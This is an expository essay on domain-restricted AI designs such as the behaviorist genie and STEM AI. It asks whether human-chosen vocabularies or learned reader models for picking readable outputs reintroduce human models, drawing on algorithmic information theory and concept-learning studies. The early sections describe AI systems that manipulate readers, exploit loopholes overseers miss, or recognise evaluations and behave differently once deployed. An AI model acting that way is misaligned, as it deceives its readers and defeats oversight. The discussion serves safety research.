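# Fixed human-authored vocabularies and learned reader models in AI systems restricted to a technical domain

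## Why an AI that does not model people still needs readable output

Domain-restricted AI is a proposed kind of AI that is very capable in a technical field, such as chemistry or engineering, but knows little or nothing about people or itself. The researchers who proposed it worry that an advanced system could deceive or outwit the people in charge of it. Deceiving someone takes some knowledge of how that person thinks. If a system can design a catalyst or prove a theorem without such knowledge, perhaps its developers should leave that knowledge out.

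They would leave out a human model, meaning any part of a system that represents how people think, judge or behave well enough to predict them. A chatbot that learned from billions of pages of human writing has a detailed human model, while a chess program that learned only by playing against itself has almost none.

People still have to read what a restricted system produces, decide whether to trust it and act on it. So something has to select readable outputs, and what counts as readable depends on facts about people.

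### Two proposals for leaving people out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, called his version the "behaviorist genie". A genie, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's usage, is an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks set by its user. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI safety, describes a genie that does not model minds in more detail than some approved class of models permits. The name refers to B. F. Skinner's school of psychologists, who recorded what people did and avoided discussing what went on in their heads.

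The genie would lack detailed models of its users and especially of its programmers. It might also lack a detailed model of its own mind, and it would not model any distant civilizations or superintelligences. It would still model material objects and technology, and Yudkowsky judged that understanding these deeply would alone be enough for some feats that change the world's prospects. He counted the genie among the few restricted designs that might be safer to build and still worth building.

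Enforcing the restriction is the hard part. Arbital lists two broad routes. A self-modifying system could detect internally when a problem starts to involve minds and hand it over to the approved models. Or developers could build the system only from known algorithms that do not improve themselves, and approve each new subject by hand. The first route requires reliably detecting every attempt to model a person or anything people affect, which includes much of the Earth's surface. The second could overwhelm the staff if the system requested approval for a new topic about people every second.

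Yudkowsky (2015) argued in *Epistemic exclusion* that it is hard to keep an AI ignorant of one subject because facts are connected. If a naively designed AI had to predict everything in the world except the contents of one basement, it would probably construct something that is not technically a model of the basement but does the same job, because that would improve its other predictions. His second example is a mathematician who must never know whether 333 is prime. The mathematician would have to ignore the trick of adding up digits, and would also have trouble when asked for 3 × (100 + 10 + 1), since the answer is 333. Yudkowsky did allow that a practical exclusion could leak a little, since nobody needs an AI that knows nothing about people and everything about the rest of the world.

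A later proposal, which Hubinger (2020) called STEM AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, fits current machine learning better. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems from science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would then use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to make sure that it is not reasoning about anything else. Unlike Yudkowsky's genie, which might have broad knowledge of the world but be barred from one kind of modelling, a STEM AI would never be given material from outside those fields.

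The expected benefits are large. Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, mentioned protein folding, nanotechnology and cures for major illnesses. He also thought the resulting technology might put its owners so far ahead that they could invest heavily in making other kinds of AI safe.

He also thought the best possible STEM AI would probably still acquire goals that set it against people, and the hope is only that narrow training and inspection prevent this in practice. He acknowledged that a model that works only within its field could build a second model that doesn't. STEM AI also cannot help with alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, which is partly about people. So the world could end up with the technology for much more powerful AI and no better idea of how to control it.

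The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was harsher about the genie, commenting on the Arbital entry that it would be shocking if anyone accepted such a loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also doubted the safety gain, because an AI that stays under control only until it starts thinking about people has something deeply wrong with it and will probably cause harm some other way. This is a good objection to using the restriction as a substitute for other safeguards, but Yudkowsky expected the genie to need most of the usual safety work anyway and hoped the restriction would make that work easier.

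### What a human model adds to the danger

*Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 post by Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, makes the fullest case for the restriction and gives four reasons to avoid human models. First, human checks become less independent, because a system that models its checkers can fit its outputs to their judgement instead of to the task. Second, bugs become more dangerous. A flipped sign in the objective does more damage if the objective concerns human welfare than if it concerns puzzles, a system that encodes people's values gives outsiders something to threaten, and a system with a good psychological model can infer which loopholes its overseers will miss. Third, a model of a person could be detailed enough to feel pain, which makes possible what Bostrom calls mind crime, the mistreatment of minds inside a computer. Fourth, people pursue goals, so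 a system that predicts people well is more likely to contain parts that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant thought this fourth effect was small, and they did not present the whole case as decisive.

They also claimed that a system with accurate models of people is near to a system that uses those models to manipulate people. Garrabrant later explained what he meant by "near" in a conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, which Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. With enough work, someone inspecting the system might learn to tell its thoughts about physics from its thoughts about people. Telling honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones is much harder, and Garrabrant had little hope for it. A ban on all modelling of people is therefore easier to enforce than a rule that allows good uses and forbids bad ones.

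Shah agreed that inspection gets harder near manipulation but was far more optimistic about inspection. He also expected that a system would learn to reason much more easily from people than without them. He granted that some science doesn't require learning to reason from people, and gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

Garrabrant's version of the argument creates a problem for readable output. If the ban on modeling people is useful because it has no exceptions, then even a small, well-meant model of readers makes it less useful, because the inspector can no longer treat every thought about people as a warning sign.

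### Manipulation and situational awareness

Of these dangers, manipulation bears most directly on what people read. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and works only if these survive the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately gets around the listener's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. In experiments with 10,101 participants, a Google model could produce manipulative behaviour when prompted to, and conversations with it changed people's beliefs and actions. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how successfully it influenced people, which is a problem for any attempt to catch manipulation by counting such cues.

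Philosophers do not agree on how to define manipulation. Some have proposed that it is hidden influence, but *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) notes that many researchers doubt it has to be hidden. Others say that it bypasses reason, but people accept a credible witness's word without much conscious thought, and the witness has hardly manipulated them. The word "deliberately" is also a problem for a technical system, because a program that searches through a million formulas may have no intentions and still return the one that its reader wrongly accepts.

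Manipulation can be defined as selecting an output because it will sway the reader's judgement for reasons other than its merits. Under this definition, a system manipulates readers if it picks a formula because it resembles a famous law and readers accept such formulas without checking them. This is true whether or not anything in the system meant to deceive. It is not manipulation if readers accept a formula because it is accurate and clear.

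Withholding what an AI needs to manipulate people is appealing partly because the direct remedies for manipulation are poor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, finds that training a model to be truthful requires developers to define truth, and can backfire by rewarding subtler deceptions. Users who know a lot about AI are just as likely to be manipulated as other users. Leaving a good model of people accessible is also risky. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that if safety testers rely on such a model and developers get hold of it, the developers can tune their systems to pass the test.

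The second risk, situational awareness, is a system's knowledge that it is an AI, and of who trains, tests and oversees it and how. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which critically examines claims that AI systems scheme against their developers, distinguishes third-party from first-party knowledge. A system might know in general how developers evaluate language models without recognising that it is itself under evaluation now. If it did recognise this and behaved differently as a result, it could pass every test and then act otherwise in use.

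*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence on situational awareness in existing models as conflicted. Three studies report that models can describe their own training or recognise an evaluation. But a model may recognise a public test because it memorised the test, and may describe its own behaviour by repeating a learned template. Three other studies account for these possibilities more explicitly and give negative or doubtful results. In one, models failed situational awareness tasks in a constrained environment. All six studies date from 2024 and 2025, so they leave much uncertain about the newest systems.

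The concern is narrower for a domain-restricted system. A model that has seen only chemistry problems has very little evidence that it has overseers. Information about who will read its answers, and which answers they approve, would begin to provide that evidence.

### Many correct answers, few readable ones

Suppose a laboratory heats a metal block, lets it cool, and records its temperature once a minute for half an hour. It gives the thirty-one readings to a domain-restricted system and asks for a formula that fits them. The system has a generator, which produces candidate outputs, in this case formulas. It also has an evaluator, which can be any part, program or person that scores, filters or checks the candidates. Here the evaluator is a program that rejects any formula whose values differ from the readings by more than the thermometer's error.

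A great many formulas survive. Say that the room is at 20 degrees, the block started at 80, and the textbook law of cooling holds, so that after t minutes the temperature is

T = 20 + 60e^(−0.1t).

For any number x, e^(−x) equals cosh x − sinh x, where cosh and sinh are two standard functions that engineers use. So T = 20 + 60(cosh 0.1t − sinh 0.1t) gives exactly the same temperatures in a more obscure form. A polynomial of degree thirty can pass through all thirty-one readings, thermometer errors included. And to any of these formulas one can add the product

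t(t − 1)(t − 2) … (t − 30),

multiplied by any constant at all. The product is zero at every minute when the laboratory took a reading, so the fit stays the same to the last decimal place, while between the readings and after the half hour the formula goes wherever the constant sends it. Infinitely many formulas pass the evaluator. Nearly all of them are useless to a human reader.

The laboratory can't skip reading the formula and trust the fit. Testing the surviving candidates on a few held-back measurements would remove some bad ones but still leave infinitely many, because the same trick works with a longer product. More importantly, somebody has to decide whether the formula will hold for a larger block, or over a day instead of half an hour, and for that they need to see what it assumes. The same is true of a reactor design or a thousand-page proof, where more is at stake. Kumar and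 Garrabrant pointed out that, more generally, it is not obvious how to make good use of a system without human models, since information about what is useful comes from people.

So the evaluator needs a second stage, a selector that picks a readable formula out of the ones that fit.

One option is a fixed vocabulary of primitives, the basic symbols and operations that a formula may contain. People choose the primitives and assign each a number of points, and the system cannot change the list. Of the formulas that fit, the system returns the one with the fewest points, on the assumption that a formula that is short in terms people chose will usually be readable. If every number, variable and operation counts as one point (and a negative number counts as a single number), the first formula above scores eight points and the version with cosh and sinh scores thirteen. This count is a crude form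 of description length, the number of bits needed to state an object in a given language.

The alternative is a learned reader model, a model fitted to data on human readers that predicts whether they will understand, accept or prefer an output. The laboratory might show a few thousand formulas to physicists, record which ones they could explain afterwards, and train a model to predict the result for new formulas. The system would then return whichever fitting formula has the highest predicted chance of making sense to a physicist. It might well choose

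T = 20 + (80 − 20)e^(−t/10).

This version scores ten points by the count above, two more than the lowest-scoring version. It is still arguably the better answer, because it shows the room temperature, the starting temperature and the ten-minute time scale. A selector that uses information about readers can serve them better than one that only counts symbols.

But the physicists' answers contain other patterns. If physicists tend to skim any formula that looks like the law of cooling and then say they understood it, a model fitted to their answers can learn this habit too. Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a human model is a highly accurate machine-learning model of people's yes-or-no approval, and a learned reader model is very close to that. Arbital allowed an exception for a somewhat richer model of what the programmers intend, provided it is too weak for psychological manipulation. It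 is far from clear whether a model of readers can be good enough to help and still stay under that limit.

A fixed vocabulary looks harmless next to a learned reader model, and it may be. But somebody decided that the exponential should get the same complexity score as a plus sign, presumably because physicists learn it early and use it often. Kumar and Garrabrant remarked that even abstract puzzles carry some information about the people who designed them, and so does a table of complexity scores. Both methods therefore put some information about people back into a system whose developers wanted to keep it out. This leaves open which of the two also brings back manipulation and situational awareness.

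## How a vocabulary decides what counts as short

If the laboratory's vocabulary had contained cosh and sinh but no exponential, the selector would have returned something like the thirteen-point version of the cooling formula. Whoever chooses the vocabulary therefore partly decides which formula a shortest-formula rule selects. Mathematicians worked out in the 1960s how large this influence can be, and it is very large for short formulas.

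### Length in a given language

Measuring description length requires a reference language. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) explains this with two people, Alice and Bob, who can exchange only zeros and ones. Before Alice sends anything, they have to agree on a code that turns strings of bits into objects. An object's description length is then the number of bits in the shortest string that the code turns into it.

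Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the same definition for a computer. If T(p) is what the computer T prints when it runs the program p, then

K_T(x) = the length in bits of the shortest p for which T(p) = x,

and K_T(x) is infinite if no program prints x. Another computer may print x from a shorter program, so the T in K_T matters.

Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2018) point out in *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* that a richer alphabet gives shorter words. Treating each group of eight bits as one symbol cuts a text to an eighth of its length, but the text still contains the same information. Measuring length in bits corrects for this, because a symbol from a larger alphabet takes more bits. With 8 symbols, each one takes 3 bits, because three zeros or ones can be arranged in 8 ways, and with 16 symbols, each one takes 4. The laboratory's point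 score did not correct for vocabulary size, so its physicists could have added a thousand words to the vocabulary without raising the score of any formula.

### The invariance theorem

A language is universal if people can write a program in it for anything that any computer can compute. Python and LISP are both universal. The invariance theorem holds that for any two universal languages U and V there is a constant c such that

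|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

The important words are "for every x". The same c works for a three-digit number and for an encyclopedia.

The proof is short. Take the shortest LISP program that prints x. Write an interpreter in Python, meaning a Python program that reads and runs LISP programs, and put it in front. The two together are a Python program that prints x, so

K_Python(x) ≤ K_LISP(x) + the length of the interpreter.

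The interpreter is the same whatever x is. A Python interpreter written in LISP gives the same bound in the other direction, so c is at most the length of the longer interpreter. Bédard adds a technical condition that the languages must not waste space. A language whose programs were written in tally marks could still be universal, but no constant would cover the extra length of its programs.

Theorists usually ignore the choice of language because of the theorem. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the standard practice of proving only results that hold for every universal machine and stating probabilities only up to a constant factor. This is reasonable for very long strings, because the constant c stays the same as the strings grow. But the laboratory has to pick one formula, and its formulas are short. *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls the choice of machine "a fundamental problem"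 in studying the complexity of short sequences, since for any given sequence, some machine gives it the lowest possible complexity.

The theorem also shows how large a difference in length must be before the choice of language stops mattering. Suppose formula A is shorter than formula B by d bits in one language. A change of language can lengthen A by up to c bits and shorten B by up to c bits, so the theorem guarantees that A stays shorter only if d is more than 2c. With an interpreter of 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, the guarantee covers only differences above 20,000 bits. A formula with a dozen symbols takes a few dozen bits, so the guarantee doesn't cover comparisons between formulas of that size.

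The mathematician Kolmogorov saw the problem when he proved the theorem in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968, first published in Russian in 1965). He doubted that anyone could remove the constant "without explicit arbitrariness". He supposed, without proof, that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so the complexity of *War and Peace* would be practically unique. This seems right for a novel with well over a million letters. But a few hundred bits is several times the length of any formula in the laboratory's example, and Kolmogorov thought it meaningless to ask how much information the string 0110 conveys about the string 1100.

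### The search for a natural machine

Perhaps some languages are more natural than others, and the laboratory should use one of those. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows what a definition of "natural" would have to rule out. If a string s records a million coin tosses, an ordinary computer, U_nice, almost certainly needs a program of about a million bits to print it. A second computer, U_bad, prints s whenever its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with 1, U_bad skips the 1 and runs the rest as U_nice would.

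U_bad is universal, and it adds at most one bit to the shortest description of any string. Yet it cuts that of one meaningless string from about a million bits to one. U_bad is obviously rigged, but the theory treats all universal computers as equivalent.

Müller proposed that rigged computers should be hard to imitate. For example, U_bad can imitate U_nice after reading a single 1, while U_nice must read all of s before it can imitate U_bad. So he imagined a random walk among universal computers, in which each random bit moves the walk to a computer that the current one can imitate. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each computer would measure how natural that computer is.

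The random walk between universal computers doesn't settle into stable probabilities. Müller constructed an endless chain of universal computers in which each one imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so the walk can go down the chain and never return. The walk does settle for some smaller sets of computers, but somebody has to choose the set. If one set works, so does another in which a fixed rule swaps every computer's outputs, with the probabilities swapped to match. Swapping outputs amounts to renaming the things they describe. For example, a physicist describing a box of gas can list the particles' positions or their velocities first, and mathematics alone gives no reason to prefer either order. Müller concluded that every attempt to remove the constant that depends on the choice of computer must fail. His theorems cover only his own method, but any other method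 would also have to deal with renaming.

Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, were more hopeful. They counted how often each three-bit string was produced by 4,096 tiny Turing machines, which are idealized computers, and by 256 cellular automata, which are rows of cells that follow simple rules. Once they grouped strings that were mirror images or had their zeros and ones exchanged, both kinds of system ranked the groups in the same order. This is some evidence that different simple machines rank simplicity similarly, but there are only eight three-bit strings, and people chose both kinds of machine. *Algorithmic Data Analytics, Small Data Matters and Correlation versus Causation* (2013), which develops the same approach, acknowledges that it replaces the choice of a machine with a choice of how to list the machines, and claims only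 that the second choice is apparently less arbitrary.

*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* covers a method for choosing statistical models by how well they compress data. It answers the objection that a new code can make complex things simple by pointing out that the modern version of the method prescribes a particular code, which doesn't depend on how anyone writes the model down. This works well for choosing between models, but it can't help the laboratory choose between writing a curve as an exponential and writing the same curve with cosh and sinh.

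Even a natural machine might not help readers much. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff mention one candidate, a language with three basic operations, S, K and I, which combine functions with other functions. Most physicists would be unable to read a law of cooling written entirely in S, K and I. A selector for readable formulas needs a language that suits its readers, so a mathematically arbitrary choice may be sensible for laboratory use.

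### How eight new words reverse a ranking

Suppose the laboratory compares its thermometer with a better one and collects large batches of errors. The thermometer's software reports a measure of each batch's spread, and the laboratory asks the system which formula the software uses. The errors average almost exactly zero, so two formulas match the reported numbers to within rounding.

One formula is the variance, which subtracts the average error from each error, squares the results, adds them up and divides by one less than the number of errors. The other squares the errors, adds them up and divides by their number. If the thermometer later starts to read two degrees too high, the second result will rise sharply and the variance won't, so it matters which formula the laboratory uses.

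The vocabulary has eight symbols: x for the list of errors, n for how many there are, 1, Σ for adding up a list, "square", +, − and ÷. Each operation comes before the things it acts on, which makes brackets unnecessary. The variance is

÷ Σ square − x ÷ Σ x n − n 1

and the rival is

÷ Σ square x n.

At 3 bits per symbol, the variance takes 12 symbols (36 bits) and the rival takes 5 symbols (15 bits), so the selector returns the rival.

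The laboratory now adds eight words: "variance", "median", "largest", "smallest", "square root", "logarithm", "exponential" and "sine". With 16 symbols, each takes 4 bits. The variance can now be written as "variance x", and the rival is still the same five symbols.

| Formula | 8-symbol vocabulary | 16-symbol vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 12 symbols, 36 bits | 2 symbols, 8 bits |
| Rival | 5 symbols, 15 bits | 5 symbols, 20 bits |

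The selector now returns the variance. The errors are the same and both formulas fit them as well as before, but the rival's 21-bit lead has become a 12-bit lead for the variance. If an electrical engineer had chosen the eight words, the list might have included "mean square" instead of "variance". The rival would then take 8 bits and the variance 48.

Delahaye and Zenil describe this as burying complexity inside the language. The definition of variance is still just as long, but it is now in the dictionary, where the selector doesn't count it. They also note that the trick is general, because for any two strings someone can build a universal machine that reverses their order of complexity.

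A vocabulary that people write before the system produces any candidates can still favour some formulas, but nobody can have tailored it to a particular candidate. This matters because, as *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* observes, someone who has already seen a string can always design a code that shortens it to a single bit. If they have to fix the code first, the chance of shortening a random string by more than 20 bits is less than one in a million.

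### From lengths to probabilities

We can describe exactly what a vocabulary favours if it is a prefix-free code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where each codeword ends. Bédard's example uses the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 for four letters.

He proves the main result with a picture. Give each codeword the part of the line from 0 to 1 that contains all the numbers whose binary digits after the point start with that codeword. The codeword 0 gets the first half of the line, 10 gets the next quarter, and 110 and 111 get an eighth each. In general, a codeword of L bits gets a piece of length 2^(−L). The pieces can't overlap, because no codeword begins another, so together they can't be longer than the whole line. If L(x) is the length of the codeword for x, then

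the sum of 2^(−L(x)) over all x ≤ 1.

This is the Kraft inequality. It also works in reverse, since any list of lengths that satisfies it belongs to some prefix-free code.

Nonnegative numbers that add up to at most 1 can serve as probabilities, with any shortfall counting as the probability of no output. So every prefix-free code defines a probability distribution in which x has probability 2^(−L(x)). Conversely, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives the standard rule that an outcome with probability P gets a codeword of −log₂ P bits, rounded up. Bédard illustrates this with a race between eight horses. The favourite wins half the time and gets a 1-bit codeword, while each of the four outsiders wins one race in 64 and gets a 6-bit codeword. Reporting a winner then takes 2 bits on average, instead of the 3 needed if all codewords had the same length.

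The laboratory's formulas are also prefix-free, meaning that no complete formula is the beginning of a longer one. Each operation takes a known number of inputs, so a reader can tell when a formula is complete. *Large-scale network motif analysis using compression* (2017) suggests a way to picture the resulting probabilities, which is to feed random bits to the decoder until it produces something. In the 8-symbol vocabulary, every three coin tosses pick a symbol until the formula is complete. This produces the rival once in 32,768 attempts and the variance about once in 69 billion. With the 16-symbol vocabulary and four tosses per symbol, it produces the variance once in 256 attempts and the rival about once in a million.

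A vocabulary that assigns a fixed length to each primitive is therefore formally a probability distribution over outputs. The shortest formula that fits is also the most probable one that fits, so people who choose primitives are choosing which outputs to favour, even if they don't think of it that way. Some working software uses this deliberately. Context tree weighting, a compression method described by Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, writes each candidate model as a prefix-free string and gives it a weight of 2^(−length).

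Eight symbols at 3 bits each take up an eighth of the code space apiece, which fills it. The Kraft inequality therefore allows a ninth symbol only if another symbol's code gets longer, and the laboratory can choose which. If it lengthens + to 4 bits and gives "variance" the other half of the space that + used to have, "variance x" takes 7 bits and the rival stays at 15, because the rival contains no plus sign. The choice of code lengths can change the ranking as much as the choice of words can.

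The distribution implied by a code's lengths need not predict any reader. The lengths in the horse race came from facts about horses, but the same arithmetic turns any code into probabilities, whatever its designers had in mind. ASCII, a standard code for English text on computers, uses 7 bits for every character, so its distribution makes "q" exactly as likely as "e". Its designers surely knew that "e" is more common and found equal lengths convenient. The 8-symbol vocabulary uses 3 bits for every symbol, which likewise makes the plus sign as likely as the list of errors. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* similarly defends the general preference for short descriptions as a good strategy, not as a belief that simple models are more likely to be true.

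The probabilities also measure the wrong thing. A probability of 1 in 256 for "variance x" is its share of a total divided among all possible formulas. A learned reader model would estimate something else, such as the chance that a physicist who sees "variance x" will understand it. That chance might be 95% for "variance x" and for a thousand other formulas as well.

The assumption that short formulas are usually readable still needs to be tested on people, and it can easily fail. Kolmogorov saw an important disadvantage in his measure, which ignores how hard it is to get from a program to its output. Some very short programs would take an extremely long time to run. A short formula can be similarly hard to read if each of its words stands for a page of definitions that the reader has never learned. Showing that a table of costs matches how people think therefore requires evidence about people,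 and whether a good match would make the table a human model is a separate question.

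## What a chosen set of primitives reveals about human minds

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how people learn rules from examples. Some explain their results with a language of thought, a set of basic concepts that a person combines into more complicated ones. These concepts are primitives, much like those in the laboratory's vocabulary. If the primitives people choose for a machine resemble the ones they think with, the machine's vocabulary also describes its readers' minds.

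### Short rules are easier to learn

Suppose that someone is learning from examples which cards belong to a group. In one game the group contains every card that is red or square, including the red squares. In another it leaves the red squares out. With the words "and", "or" and "not", the first rule is

red or square,

which mentions two features. The second rule mentions four:

(red and not square) or (square and not red).

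In a 2000 paper, the psychologist Jacob Feldman used the number of features in the shortest such formula, called the concept's Boolean complexity, to predict how hard people would find it to learn a wide range of concepts. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) summarizes the result as a strong negative correlation between complexity and ease of learning. The idea that people look for the simplest rule differed from most theories of the time, which, according to the review *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, assumed that people store examples without summarizing them.

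Feldman's result depends on his choice of words. If the language also has "xor", meaning one or the other but not both, the second rule becomes "red xor square" and is as short as the first. The invariance theorem doesn't help, because it guarantees nothing about formulas this short. But if people do find the second rule harder, that is some evidence that they think without a basic word for "xor".

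The difficulty might have nothing to do with a vocabulary, so this evidence isn't conclusive. *Information Acquisition Under Resource Limitations in a Noisy Environment* (2020) describes Vigo's measure of complexity, which depends on how often changing one feature of an object moves it into or out of the group. For "red or square but not both", changing either feature always does, so the rule gets the maximum complexity without anyone having to choose primitives.

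### Eleven languages and an alien word

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, in *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (2016), used the dependence on words to find out which words people think with. They told 1,596 people online that "wudsy" was a word in an alien language and asked them to work out its meaning. Each participant saw a set of one to five shapes, which varied in colour and size, and marked the wudsy ones. The right answers then appeared and stayed on the screen while the participant went on to the next set. Participants who made any mistake had to wait five seconds.

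A participant who finished saw 25 sets and gave about 75 answers. The word had 108 possible meanings, from "circle" to "exactly one other element is blue". For each meaning the researchers prepared two series of examples, and about 20 people worked through each series. Participants were right 78% of the time, compared with 56% for guessing.

For the simpler meanings, the researchers compared eleven languages. One had only "and", "or" and "not". Another added "implies" and "if and only if". A third had only NAND, meaning "not both". These three languages can express the same rules. For example, "A or B" can be written as NAND(NAND(A, A), NAND(B, B)). But the length of a rule depends on the language. "Not both circle and blue" takes one operation in the NAND language and two in the language with "and", "or" and "not", while "circle and blue" takes three in the NAND language and one in the other.

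People were more accurate on "circle and blue". This is only weak evidence against NAND, because guessing works better for some rules than others, and a participant can score well with a rule that is nearly right. So the researchers tried to predict each answer.

Their model gives each rule a starting probability, which is usually higher for shorter rules. After each set, it raises the probability of the rules that fit the correct answers so far and lowers the rest. It predicts how many people will call a new object wudsy by adding up the probabilities of all the rules that make it wudsy. If wudsy means "circle and not blue", the model gives "circle" a higher probability at first, so it predicts that people will start by wrongly accepting blue circles. It predicts that this mistake will last longer if "circle and not blue" is very long in the language, so each language gives a different learning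 curve.

The researchers also had to fit several numbers to people's answers, including a probability for each primitive, a rate of random answers and a rate of forgetting. An example ten places back counted about a tenth as much as the latest one. They fitted these numbers to one series of examples for each meaning and tested the model on the other series.

| Model | Variation explained in individual answers | Variation explained in average difficulty |
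|---|---|---|
| "And", "or", "not", "implies", "if and only if" | 88% | 60% |
| "And", "or", "not" | 87% | 70% |
| NAND only | 84% | 61% |
| All five words, but no preference for short rules | 77% | 6% |
| Comparison with earlier examples, no rules | 55% | 15% |

The five-word language did best on the main measure, the probability it assigned to the new answers. Its lead over the three-word language was not statistically significant, and the order of the top four languages changed between runs. The NAND language did significantly worse. People seem to think with more logical words than they strictly need, though the experiment doesn't show exactly which ones.

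Some of the 108 meanings, such as "there is another object of the same colour", need words for quantity. Over the whole set, the best language added "some", "all" and "at most one". It explained 66% of the variation in answers, compared with 58% for the five-word language. Words for quantifying over features, as in "there is a colour that all the objects share", made every language worse. *Quantification and the language of thought*, which reports a separate learning study, also concludes that people quantify over objects more readily than over features.

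People wrote all eleven languages, but some describe people more accurately than others do. So a vocabulary isn't an accurate model of human thought just because a human chose it. NAND is a reasonable choice for minimizing the number of primitives, but it is a poorer guide to how people learn.

The table also shows that the list of words matters less than the preference for short rules. Replacing the five words with NAND makes the model's predictions of individual answers four percentage points worse but doesn't affect its predictions of average difficulty. Dropping the preference for short rules makes the predictions of individual answers eleven points worse and removes nearly all of the model's ability to predict which concepts people find hard. Much of the model's information about people was therefore outside the vocabulary. A list of primitives can't predict behaviour without assumptions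 about how people use it, so I would call it only a possible part of a human model.

The experiment also measured how people learn a rule from examples, whereas the laboratory's physicists read a formula they already have. Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge that a different task might bring out different primitives, even NAND.

### Languages for key presses and puzzles

Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013), in *LT²C²*, designed a language to resemble human thought from the start. One of its two operations prints a 0 or a 1, and the other repeats something a given number of times. It can shorten 1001001001 to "100 three times, then 1". Unlike a general-purpose programming language, it has no short description of the binary digits of π. The designers left out the operations this would need because people don't notice that pattern either, so the omissions reflect human thought as much as the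 two operations do.

An experiment tested 38 students and graduates who understood the theory of randomness. In each of four rounds, they pressed the left or right arrow key 120 times and tried to be random. Their sequences had shorter descriptions than a computer's random sequences, with an average length of 48.4 compared with 53.0 for the computer's. A program that guessed the next key by looking for the continuation with the shortest description was right 56% of the time on the participants' sequences and about 50% of the time on the computer's.

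When the researchers adjusted the costs of printing and repeating to each participant, the program was right 58% of the time. They fitted the costs to the first 80 presses of a round and tested them on the last 80, so 40 presses were in both groups. The overlap probably didn't matter much, since the same adjustment brought no significant gain on random sequences.

Two operations whose costs people set in advance contain a little information about how people behave. Fitting the costs to a person's key presses makes the language a very small learned model of that person. It is then no longer strictly a fixed vocabulary, even though its operations are the same.

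The vocabulary in LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, was instead designed for solving the puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Its 160 primitives select, rotate and recolour shapes on a grid. For each wrong answer people gave, the researchers asked a language model to change a few lines of a correct program so that it produced the same answer. This worked for 49.1% of the errors left after they removed likely misclicks and other trivial mistakes.

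In one puzzle, the correct program picks the least common shape, while the program for the most frequent error picks the rightmost one. That simpler rule fits the first two examples but fails on the third. On the puzzles with human-written solutions, the programs for errors were 19% shorter than the correct programs. As a control, the language model edited the correct programs without changing their answers, which made them only 5% shorter.

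The language model received each wrong answer before it proposed a program, so the 49.1% measures how well the vocabulary can describe human errors after they occur. The vocabulary can describe AI errors at least as well, since the same method reproduced between 51.5% and 62.8% of the wrong answers from two AI models, one of which the researchers ran at three levels of effort. These programs were also shorter than the controls. Given a human error and an AI error on the same puzzle, a classifier that used changes in the primitives correctly identified which was which about two-thirds of the time.

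This suggests that the vocabulary mostly describes the puzzles, and that it can express the mistakes anyone makes on them. The comparison is imperfect, though, because both AI models had learned from human writing.

### Minds or subject matter

Perhaps good primitives generally reflect their subject rather than the minds of the people who chose them. The exponential is useful for describing cooling because a hot object loses heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than the room. Physicists with very different minds would probably need it too. If most of the laboratory's primitives are like this, a system that already understands physics can learn little about physicists from the list.

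In 1972 Roger Schank proposed that a small set of primitive actions, eventually about eleven, could describe any event. They include transferring possession, changing location, passing on information and taking something into the body. Schank relied on his intuitions about language. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (Balogh, 2026) seems to offer a way to test his primitives. If a program designed only to compress descriptions of events arrives at the same ones, they may reflect the structure of events themselves.

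Balogh's program represents an event by the facts that hold before and after it. When John gives Mary a book, "John has book" disappears and "Mary has book" appears. The program starts with four general operations, which add a fact, remove one, move a property between two things or change a value. Describing the gift with the general "move" takes five units, one to select the operation and four to fill in John, Mary, "has" and the book. A special operation with "has" built in takes four units per use. Adding it to the library takes five units, so saving one unit per use offsets the addition after five uses. From 500 artificial events, the program built special operations that match Schank's primitives for possession, location and information. It also built one for consumption, which survived only in a larger collection.

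But Balogh wrote the artificial events himself, from templates in seven categories, five of which he labelled with Schank's primitives. He also chose the relations "has", "location" and "knows". The program groups events by relation and builds special operations for the relations that occur often, so it was very likely to find the ones he had put in. Balogh answers a similar objection by pointing out that the program discards operations that don't save enough. But how much an operation saves depends on how often its relation occurs, and the templates determined that frequency in the artificial data.

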